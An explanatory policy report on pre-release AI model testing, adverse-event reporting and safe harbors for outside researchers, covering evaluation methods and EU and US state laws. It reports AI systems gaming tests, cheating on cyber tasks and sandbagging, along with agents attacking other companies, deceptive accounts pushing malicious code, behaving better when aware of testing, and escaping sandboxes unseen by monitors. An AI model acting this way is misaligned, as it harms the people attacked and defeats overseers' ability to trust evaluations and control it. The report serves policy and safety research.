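# Pre-release testing, incident reporting and researcher safe harbors as ways to gather evidence about AI risks

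## Why would governments need new tools to learn about AI risks?

Pre-release testing, incident reporting and legal protection for independent researchers are three ways to gather evidence about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). All three respond to the problem that the few companies building frontier models also hold most of the records that would show how dangerous those models are. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them.

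A developer has its own test results, logs of what people asked its models to do, and internal accounts of what went wrong. Legislators, users and outside scientists see what the company chooses to publish. Much of this is in the system card, a document released with a model that describes the developer's tests and their results.

Outsiders tend not to know what data a company trained its model on, what safety problems came up during development, or how the model did on internal tests, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for governments to which more than 100 experts contributed. Companies have some good reasons to withhold this information, including trade secrets and security. But outsiders cannot easily recreate the evidence, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that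 cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.

Those internal systems became a political matter in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of the US Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety.

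*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose each of 100 pieces of information. The average score was about 41, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. Companies disclosed even less about what happens after release. They met a quarter of the criteria on usage data, and none gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because good capability scores help to sell a model, while risk results could invite lawsuits.

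The average had been 58 a year earlier, but that fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 criteria were new and only nine were unchanged. Harder questions may explain much of it. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores also describe the flagship models of May 2025, before the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect that August.

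### The evidence dilemma

Legislators who lack this information still have to decide what to do, a position Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change within months, but evidence about their effects takes longer to collect and assess. If a government acts early, on thin evidence, its measures may be "ineffective or even harmful", but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

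Their report contains an example of each danger. Some governments have based safety duties on how much computing power a developer uses to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's results by giving it more computing power while it answers, so a rule with a fixed training threshold may miss models it should cover. The danger of waiting is clearest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall the copies if someone discovers a dangerous ability after release.

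The *International AI Safety Report* has changed its wording of the dilemma. The first edition, from January 2025, warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", in a passage quoted by *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 edition replaces "unnecessary" with "harmful", which somewhat strengthens the case for caution about early rules. The 2025 edition was also more specific about the danger of waiting. It said that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all.

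A United Nations scientific panel restated the problem in July 2026, warning that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel is not fully independent of the *International AI Safety Report*, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

Governments can change the supply of evidence, which is fixed in this framing of the dilemma. They can require or encourage people to produce evidence sooner, and remove obstacles for those who already want to.

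### Three ways to produce evidence

A pre-release evaluation tests a model's abilities, behavior or safeguards before the model is released to users. The testers may be the developer's own staff, outside specialists, or government bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A test might measure how well a model finds security holes in software, or whether a person with little training gets further toward making a biological weapon with the model's help. The results can change how a company releases a model. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

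An adverse-event report is a structured account of a harm or a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not), sent to a body that collects such accounts. US health agencies already collect reports of medical problems that follow vaccination, and NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation safety on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. For AI, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public AI Incidents Monitor. Bommasani and colleagues note that the monitor draws mostly on press reports, so it is likely to miss events that no journalist hears about.

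Third-party research is the study of an AI system by people who neither work for its developer nor act on its behalf. These researchers often get access to a model as customers do, by accepting its terms of service, the contract that governs use of the product. Many of these contracts prohibit tests that safety research requires. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher has to try to get around its refusals, and the company may respond by closing the researcher's account or suing. A safe harbor is a promise or a law that protects researchers who follow set rules from lawsuits, prosecution or loss of their accounts. It helps produce evidence indirectly, by protecting good-faith research, which aims to find and fix problems, takes care to avoid harm and discloses its findings responsibly.

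Some AI policy proposals also use "safe harbor" to mean shielding developers from legal liability if they meet certain standards. This differs from a researcher safe harbor, which protects people who look for flaws in AI products.

The three tools look at different moments and draw on different people:

| Tool | When it looks | Who produces the evidence | Risks it sees best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | Before release | Developers, outside testers, government bodies | Dangers that testers can name in advance, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks |
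| Adverse-event reporting | After release | Developers and users, who report to a collecting body | Harms in actual use, including ones that nobody predicted |
| Safe harbor for third-party research | At any time, once researchers have access | Academics, security researchers and other outsiders | Flaws that the developer did not look for, or has reasons not to publish |

### A proposal that joins the three

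In July 2025, 20 scholars combined all three tools in one proposal, published in the journal *Science*. Its central idea is that policy should speed up the production of evidence, so that a shortage of good evidence does not paralyze lawmakers. The lead author, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, explains this in *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview with the university's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

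The scholars want governments to give developers reasons to test their models before release and to bring in outside testers. They also want developers and testers to publish how much time and access the testers had, whether the developer paid them, whether they were free to report bad news, and what the developer did with the findings. Readers need these details to interpret a clean result, which means little if the testers had three days and a contract that forbade criticism.

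The scholars propose that large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices to governments and especially to the public. Most existing rules, including the EU's AI Act, send safety information mainly to governments. The scholars object that journalists, academics and civil-society groups are often the first to notice harm, but cannot use information that only regulators can see.

The scholars find the least groundwork in post-deployment monitoring, which means tracking a model once people are using it. Databases of AI incidents exist, but as of mid-2025 no precise standards specified who has to report, what counts as an adverse event, or who should be told. California's SB 53, a later law on frontier models, sets these rules for the developers it covers.

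One recommendation is a safe harbor for third-party research, modeled on computer security, where researchers who follow established rules and disclose flaws responsibly already have some protection.

The proposal also covers how governments should act on evidence. The scholars favor "if-then" arrangements, in which a government decides in advance which finding will trigger which response. Two legislators who disagree about whether AI will be able to help build a biological weapon next year or in twenty years can still agree on what should happen if a test shows that it can. Bommasani acknowledges in the Stanford HAI interview that people have used the demand for more evidence to block regulation, a problem that if-then arrangements partly address.

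The scholars also want governments to concentrate on *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds to what existing technology poses. A model adds little risk by reciting a dangerous recipe that a search engine can find in ten minutes, but it may add a good deal by explaining to a novice why an experiment failed. To measure marginal risk, a tester needs to compare, for example, people who have the model with people who have only a search engine.

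How much risk a new model appears to add depends on what it is compared with. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues compare AI models with earlier technologies such as search engines. Some AI companies also compare a new model with existing AI models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Suppose an attacker's chance of success rises by two percentage points with each of five successive models. The fifth model adds two points compared with the fourth, but ten compared with the search engine people had before the first. A company that compares each model only with the previous one could therefore describe every release as a small increase in risk.

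### "Trust but verify" in California

A month earlier, in June 2025, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom of California had presented similar ideas. Newsom had asked three academic leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to report on how the state should govern AI. He made the request in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that aimed in part to make developers' safety practices more transparent. All three academics also signed the *Science* proposal, and Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report. Bommasani also worked on the transparency index and belonged to the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

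Bommasani and colleagues sum up their approach as "trust but verify". The state accepts that developers know their own technology best, asks them to publish what they know, and makes sure that other people can check it.

The argument for checking AI companies' claims about risk rests on history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public campaigns cast doubt on it. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report adds that AI companies may not share those motives, and that many of them have published safety policies. The analogy shows what can happen when the company that profits from a product also controls the evidence about it, but not that this is happening in AI.

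The report sets out eight principles. Policy should balance the benefits of AI against its material risks, draw on many kinds of evidence, treat early design choices as hard to undo, and give companies incentives to behave safely. It should also increase transparency, partly through whistleblower protections and third-party evaluation, and set up adverse-event reporting. The thresholds for which companies a rule covers should fit the rule's purpose.

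The principle about evidence eases the dilemma most. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. If lawmakers accepted only observed harm as evidence, they would have to wait for harm to happen before they could act.

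The report endorses no particular bill, but it makes fairly specific suggestions about reporting, such as requiring developers to report adverse events, letting users report them voluntarily, and starting with a narrow list of harms. It also suggests that developers could be exempt from mandatory reporting if they test their models sufficiently before release and publish a summary of the results. The exemption would reward testing, but exempt developers would no longer have to send reports, which can reveal harms that no tester thought to look for.

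## What can testing a model before release show, and what does it miss?

A pre-release evaluation can give strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, because one clear demonstration is enough. Showing that a model lacks the ability is harder, because a poor score may mean that the model cannot do the task or that the testers gave it poor instructions, ran out of time or chose the wrong task.

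### From a test result to a claim about risk

Testers start by naming a harm, such as a small group making a dangerous virus with a model's help. Letting volunteers try this would be unsafe, so testers measure a stand-in, such as the quality of a written laboratory plan. They try to get the model's best performance on that task by giving it tools, good instructions and enough time, a step called elicitation. They compare the result with a threshold, with what people achieve without AI, or with both, and infer from this how much the model would add to the original danger.

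Capability tests measure what a model can do. Behavior tests measure what it tends to do, such as whether it misleads its user or carries out a malicious request. Safeguard tests measure how much effort it takes to defeat the protections around a model, including filters that block dangerous requests.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) covers capability, behavior and safeguards. On capability, Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. On behavior, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when tested as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer without the finished product's extra safeguards. On safeguards, the company found no evidence of a critical-severity "jailbreak" (a method for getting around a model's safety rules). Reading only the safeguards result would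 give a much more favorable impression than reading only the behavior result.

The distinction also matters because one model can become several products. In June 2026, Anthropic launched the same underlying model under two names, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted. A capability test of the model applies to both products, but a test of Fable 5's safeguards reveals little about Mythos 5.

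Safeguard tests rarely end in a simple pass, so their results are best read as a measure of how much time and skill an attacker needs. UK AISI's testers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works in general, for one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, according to a UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025).

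### A worked example from biology

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a trial that follows all of these steps. The harm in question was the model helping someone make a known biological weapon. As a stand-in for that task, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in bioweapons or biodefense, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

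Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, to draw out its full ability. Twelve participants had 16 hours to do the work using this version with search and research tools. In five more runs, the model worked alone with a wider set of tools, in case the participants were not getting the best out of it.

Anthropic set its threshold at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10 percent of the 18. Its baseline was a control group of six people with only the internet. It also compared the results with those of two earlier models.

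| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The trained biologists who used Mythos Preview did significantly better than the control group, but they stayed well short of the threshold. Their best protocol had two critical failures and would not have worked, and nobody produced a complete one.

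The comparison with the control group measures marginal risk, while the threshold shows whether people do well enough for the plan to be dangerous. Anthropic measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker, so its baseline does not rise with every release.

The trial had only ten people in each group, so a difference of one or two failures between models is weak evidence that one is more dangerous. The Opus 4.5 group made fewer critical errors than the Opus 4.6 group, even though Opus 4.5 is older than Opus 4.6. Chance may explain some of that gap. Working conditions may also have contributed, because Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three.

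The trial overstates the real danger in one way and may understate it in another. It tested participants on writing a protocol, which is easier than laboratory work, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between plan and execution. But the participants were already trained biologists, and several of the experts who probed the model in a separate exercise found that it helps most where the user knows least. A novice might therefore gain more from it than these participants did, though from a lower starting point.

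Anthropic also relied on other tests, which gave mixed results. On multiple-choice questions about virology that included images, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, against an expert average of 0.221. It passed the company's threshold of 0.80 on two long virology tasks, with scores of 0.81 and 0.94. On a test of whether it could get dangerous DNA orders past the screening that DNA suppliers use, it did worse than two earlier models. No formula combines these results, so someone had to judge how much weight to give each.

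The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this part of the process in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on a later Anthropic system card. Mowshowitz agrees that the new model had not reached the company's threshold for novel biological weapons, but asks what score would have reached it. Graders gave no report written with the model more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If a company does not name the decisive score in advance, it may never have to act. The "if-then" arrangements in the *Science* proposal would require such a number.

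MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's judgment about the biological risk of Mythos 5.1, an intermediate model. In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, it encouraged the company to run larger trials with human participants and to work with third parties on new tests for novel weapons. Larger trials would reduce the noise that comes from small groups, but they take longer and cost more, and developers usually run these trials in the weeks before a launch.

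### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, testers usually set this chance at 5 percent and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

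If a model completes 1,000 trials with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 percent. The true rate may be far lower, even zero. If it were above 0.3 percent, 1,000 trials would produce no failures less than one time in twenty.

By the same formula, a tester must run about 3 million trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once. A test with 1,000 trials has only a 0.1 percent chance of catching it. Yet the same failure would happen about 100 times a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations.

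| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |

How much this matters depends on how harmful the failure is. A hundred rude answers a day are a nuisance, but it would be a disaster if a hundred people a day got real help with a weapon.

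With enough money, automated tests can be run millions of times, but trials with human participants cannot. None of the 12 biologists who worked with Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol. By the same formula, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 22 percent among similar people.

All these figures hold only if the trials are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are. Otherwise, the upper bound applies only to the kind of conversation that the testers sampled. Suppose one real conversation in 100 runs much longer than any in the test, and the model fails in one of every 1,000 such conversations. The product would then fail about 1,000 times a day, and short trials would not reveal these failures, however many the testers ran.

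Repeating scenarios can also make a test seem more informative than it is. A tester who runs 50 scenarios 20 times each has 1,000 trials, but if the model tends to fail in a given scenario either every time or never, those trials provide little more information than 50 would. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 6 percent, 20 times higher than the simple calculation gives.

People who want a model to misbehave keep trying prompts until one works, then reuse it. A low average failure rate on ordinary prompts doesn't rule out such a prompt, so safeguard tests instead measure how much effort a determined attacker needs to find one.

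Testers who concentrate on situations where failure is most likely may find failures in a few thousand trials that random sampling would take millions to find. But the failure rate in such a test doesn't translate into a rate in real use unless someone also knows how often those situations arise. Developers can also search old records. After Claude models entered outside systems during tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes.

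### Weak elicitation

A test understates a model's ability if the testers do not know how to use the model well. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) lists several weaknesses that stopped the model from replacing an expert, such as inventing citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions. Anthropic expects that better prompting and supporting software could fix some of them. A determined group with a few months to experiment might therefore get more from the model than Anthropic's testers did.

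Better elicitation can have a large effect on test results. In one exercise, Anthropic paired three plant disease specialists and three generalist biologists with experts in using language models, and asked each pair to design a defense for a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. Anthropic called this the strongest sign from any single evaluation that the model was nearing its threshold for novel weapons. Six teams are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that testing a biologist paired with a skilled operator reveals more than testing a biologist alone.

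A low score can also come from the style of an answer. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of the long virology tasks, below Mythos Preview's 0.81 and just under the threshold of 0.80. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers, which left out small steps that earned marks, and did not treat it as a real loss of ability. Someone who applied the threshold strictly would have judged the model safer than its predecessor on that task.

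Developers have some good ways to reduce the risk that tests understate what a model can do. Anthropic removes refusals before testing, gives the model tools, studies failed attempts to improve the instructions, and reports the highest score from several versions of the model. When it gave models more time and the written reports of eight earlier attempts at a biological design task, their results improved on nearly every measure. These methods don't prove that the testers found the best performance, but outsiders can judge how thorough a developer was if it publishes what it tried.

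A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026), UK AISI found that models can sandbag when told to, but had no evidence of models doing it unprompted. Several generations of models have come out since that summary.

Tests can also overstate a model's ability, because a model may exploit a loophole and earn a score for a task it did not really do. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that UK AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. UK AISI treats its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds because its detection software may miss some cases. The remedy is for evaluators to read what the model did as well as its score. Cheating also gives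 some evidence of how a model behaves when it has a goal and a way to cut corners.

### Short testing time

Outside testers often have little time with a model before its launch. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models independently, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR would have needed to build more hard tasks to find the limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and on limited information from Anthropic.

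METR had ten business days of access to the next model, Mythos 5.1. In its summary of that evaluation (2026), METR called its assessment preliminary and explained that it relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Using the developer's own records makes sense when time is short, because they contain far more than an outsider could produce in two weeks. But the outside opinion then depends on the developer's evidence being accurate and complete, which is part of what an outside evaluation should check.

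Evaluators face less time pressure when their work is not tied to a launch date. METR also assessed more broadly how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using much more internal information. Its Mythos 5.2 summary (2026) refers readers to that assessment for a fuller picture. An evaluator that follows a company continuously can build harder tasks between releases, but it may reach its conclusions too late to affect any particular launch.

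### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It weakens tests of behavior because a model may act well only while it expects to be evaluated. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and that dangerous abilities could therefore escape detection before release.

By the end of the year, at least one leading model routinely considered that it might be in a test. In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. The figure measures how often the model considered this possibility, not how often doing so changed its behavior.

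Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated behavior tests. In 43 percent of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and argues that they leave out the most useful fact, which is whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. Anthropic offered little or no estimate of this effect, and without one, readers cannot correct the test results for it.

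*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows one way to measure how recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. The experiment put models in a situation that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Adding the line reduced the share of runs with cheating from 34 to 7 percent for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1. If the Fable 5.2 result held generally, a test that the model recognized would understate its cheating about fivefold. This evidence is thin. The work took a couple of days and used a single artificial setting, with the line that had looked most revealing in earlier work, and peralice called the findings tentative.

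Good test results are also hard to interpret when a model may know it is being tested, because it could behave well for that reason alone. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests that followed a security incident, and Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, as XenoSpectrum reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

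Bad behavior in a test keeps much more of its value as evidence. UK AISI's researchers found that a model's belief that nothing was real is not a reliable excuse for it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the conditions of the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can still hurt them. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

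Capability tests are less affected than behavior tests when a model detects that it is being tested. A high score on a biology test still requires knowledge of biology, so it remains good evidence of danger. Detecting the test would hide an ability only if the model deliberately underperformed.

Developers can also watch models outside formal tests. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and has other AI agents look for misbehavior, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). These settings are closer to ordinary work, and a model may have less reason to suspect it is being tested.

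But monitoring is also getting harder. UK AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. Where the sandbox was weakest, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the result measures the model's ability more than it predicts what users would see.

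Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning is getting harder, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, found that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than UK AISI had expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

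Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its argument. The most practical improvement would be for developers to publish results with and without cues that a test is under way, as peralice did, but for many more situations.

### Models that change after the test

Testers often examine a version of the model that differs from the one the public receives. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2, dated September 23, 2026, concern an early snapshot of the model, which came out on November 9. Anthropic also ran its human trials of Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot, because such trials take a long time. The company then compared the early and final versions on quick automated tests and concluded that they had similar dangerous abilities. This is a reasonable check, but it can only detect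 changes that the automated tests measure.

Safeguards can change after release without any change to the model. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards sent some queries to a weaker model and triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Fable 5 still blocked work with clear potential for misuse, such as virology and toxicology. The change helped legitimate scientists, but afterward a safeguard test from June no longer described the product on sale in September.

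A developer does not have to repeat every test after such a change. If the model is the same, the June capability results still hold and only the safeguard tests need to be rerun. The developer also needs to rerun the capability tests if there are changes to the model itself, the tools it can use or the computing power it has while answering. A launch-day system card becomes less informative with each of these changes unless the developer updates it.

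### Harms that appear only with wide use

Tests of single conversations cannot find harms that arise only across many conversations. Bengio and colleagues call these systemic risks and discuss two in detail: effects on the labor market and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own informed choices. For example, people might lose their jobs if employees across an industry use a model to draft reports, even though one employee doing so puts nobody out of work. The result depends on how many firms adopt the model, what they do with the time they save and how fast workers can retrain, none of which a developer can observe before release.

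A small flaw can also do serious harm when a model is widely used. If thousands of companies rely on the same model to write software, and the model tends to make the same security mistake, an attacker who discovers the mistake can exploit it against all of them. A tester might find the mistake before release but could not know how many companies would copy it into their products.

Pre-release tests can measure some of the factors that determine whether a model could help shift public opinion. Anthropic tests how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, and found that a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training was more capable at this than Opus 5. That is a useful warning of what a propagandist could do, but the effect on public opinion also depends on how many people see the messages, how they respond and what rival campaigns do.

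A staged release can catch some of what testing misses, because the developer can watch a limited group use the model before opening it to everyone. Mythos 5 went first to selected defenders of computer systems. Such a group can reveal problems that arise in security work, but students, patients and people looking for company use a model differently. Some effects also take years and millions of users to develop.

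## Who must test models before release, and who may check the results?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them. US states mostly require large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements, and no federal law requires a company to test a model before release.

"Mandatory testing" often refers to four separate duties: to run tests, to publish the results, to let an outsider test the model, and to wait for approval before release. A law can impose one without the others. A developer that must run tests may be allowed to keep the results secret. One that must publish its results may satisfy the law by reporting that it tested very little. An outside tester may find a serious problem and have no right to tell anyone but the developer. Officials can approve or block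 a release without explaining why.

| Regime | Run tests | Publish results | Let an outsider check | Wait for approval | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk (Code only) | Yes, with exceptions (Code only); the European Commission can also test | No | Mainly officials |
| California SB 53 | Those that the developer's own framework promises | Yes, in summary | No, but the developer must disclose any outsiders' role | No | The public, except for risks from internal use |
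| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Those that the developer's own framework promises | Safety framework | No | No | The public sees the framework |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Those that the developer's own framework promises | Safety framework | Yes, annual audits from 2028 | No | The public sees the framework |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary; the government tests | No | Yes, government testers | No | Officials and the developer |
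| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary; the government tests cyber abilities | No | Yes, the government, for up to 30 days | Not on paper | Officials, and others "as appropriate" |
| White House Accord | Voluntary monitoring of model safety | No | Yes, an external auditor | No | The company and its auditor |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's testing duty applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". This term covers any large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, including both help with weapons and harms that build up through wide use. A model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The European Commission can also add models below that threshold based on their capabilities, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models* from the think tank Third Way.

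Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to evaluate such a model with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The developer must document that testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. The article also covers cybersecurity and incident reporting but does not require an outside tester.

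The Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. Signing is voluntary. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, and those that decline must show this in another way.

The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluators if the new model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for similar models could cover many releases, because developers now release new versions every few months and make the first judgment about similarity themselves.

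Before putting a model on the EU market, signatories to the Code send a report on its risks and tests to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They do not have to wait for the office's approval. Outside researchers and the public get less information, because the Code calls for published summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and companies can remove sensitive details.

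The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other regime in the table lets officials test a model over its developer's objection.

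### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure rather than limits on what models can do, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk". The law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

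The law requires a company to run any test it promises in its framework, but does not itself list tests that companies must run. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law does not require the other details in the *Science* proposal, such as how long the testers had and who paid them.

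Under SB 53, developers send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so journalists and outside scientists cannot use it to find out how a company judged the danger of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the three states' laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, since several of the tests described earlier no longer distinguish the newest models from one another. The weakness of this approach is that companies write the promises the law enforces, so a company can reduce its legal exposure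 by promising less or by writing a vague framework that is harder to violate.

A dispute over OpenAI shows how much the wording matters. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirement. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier would require particular protections.

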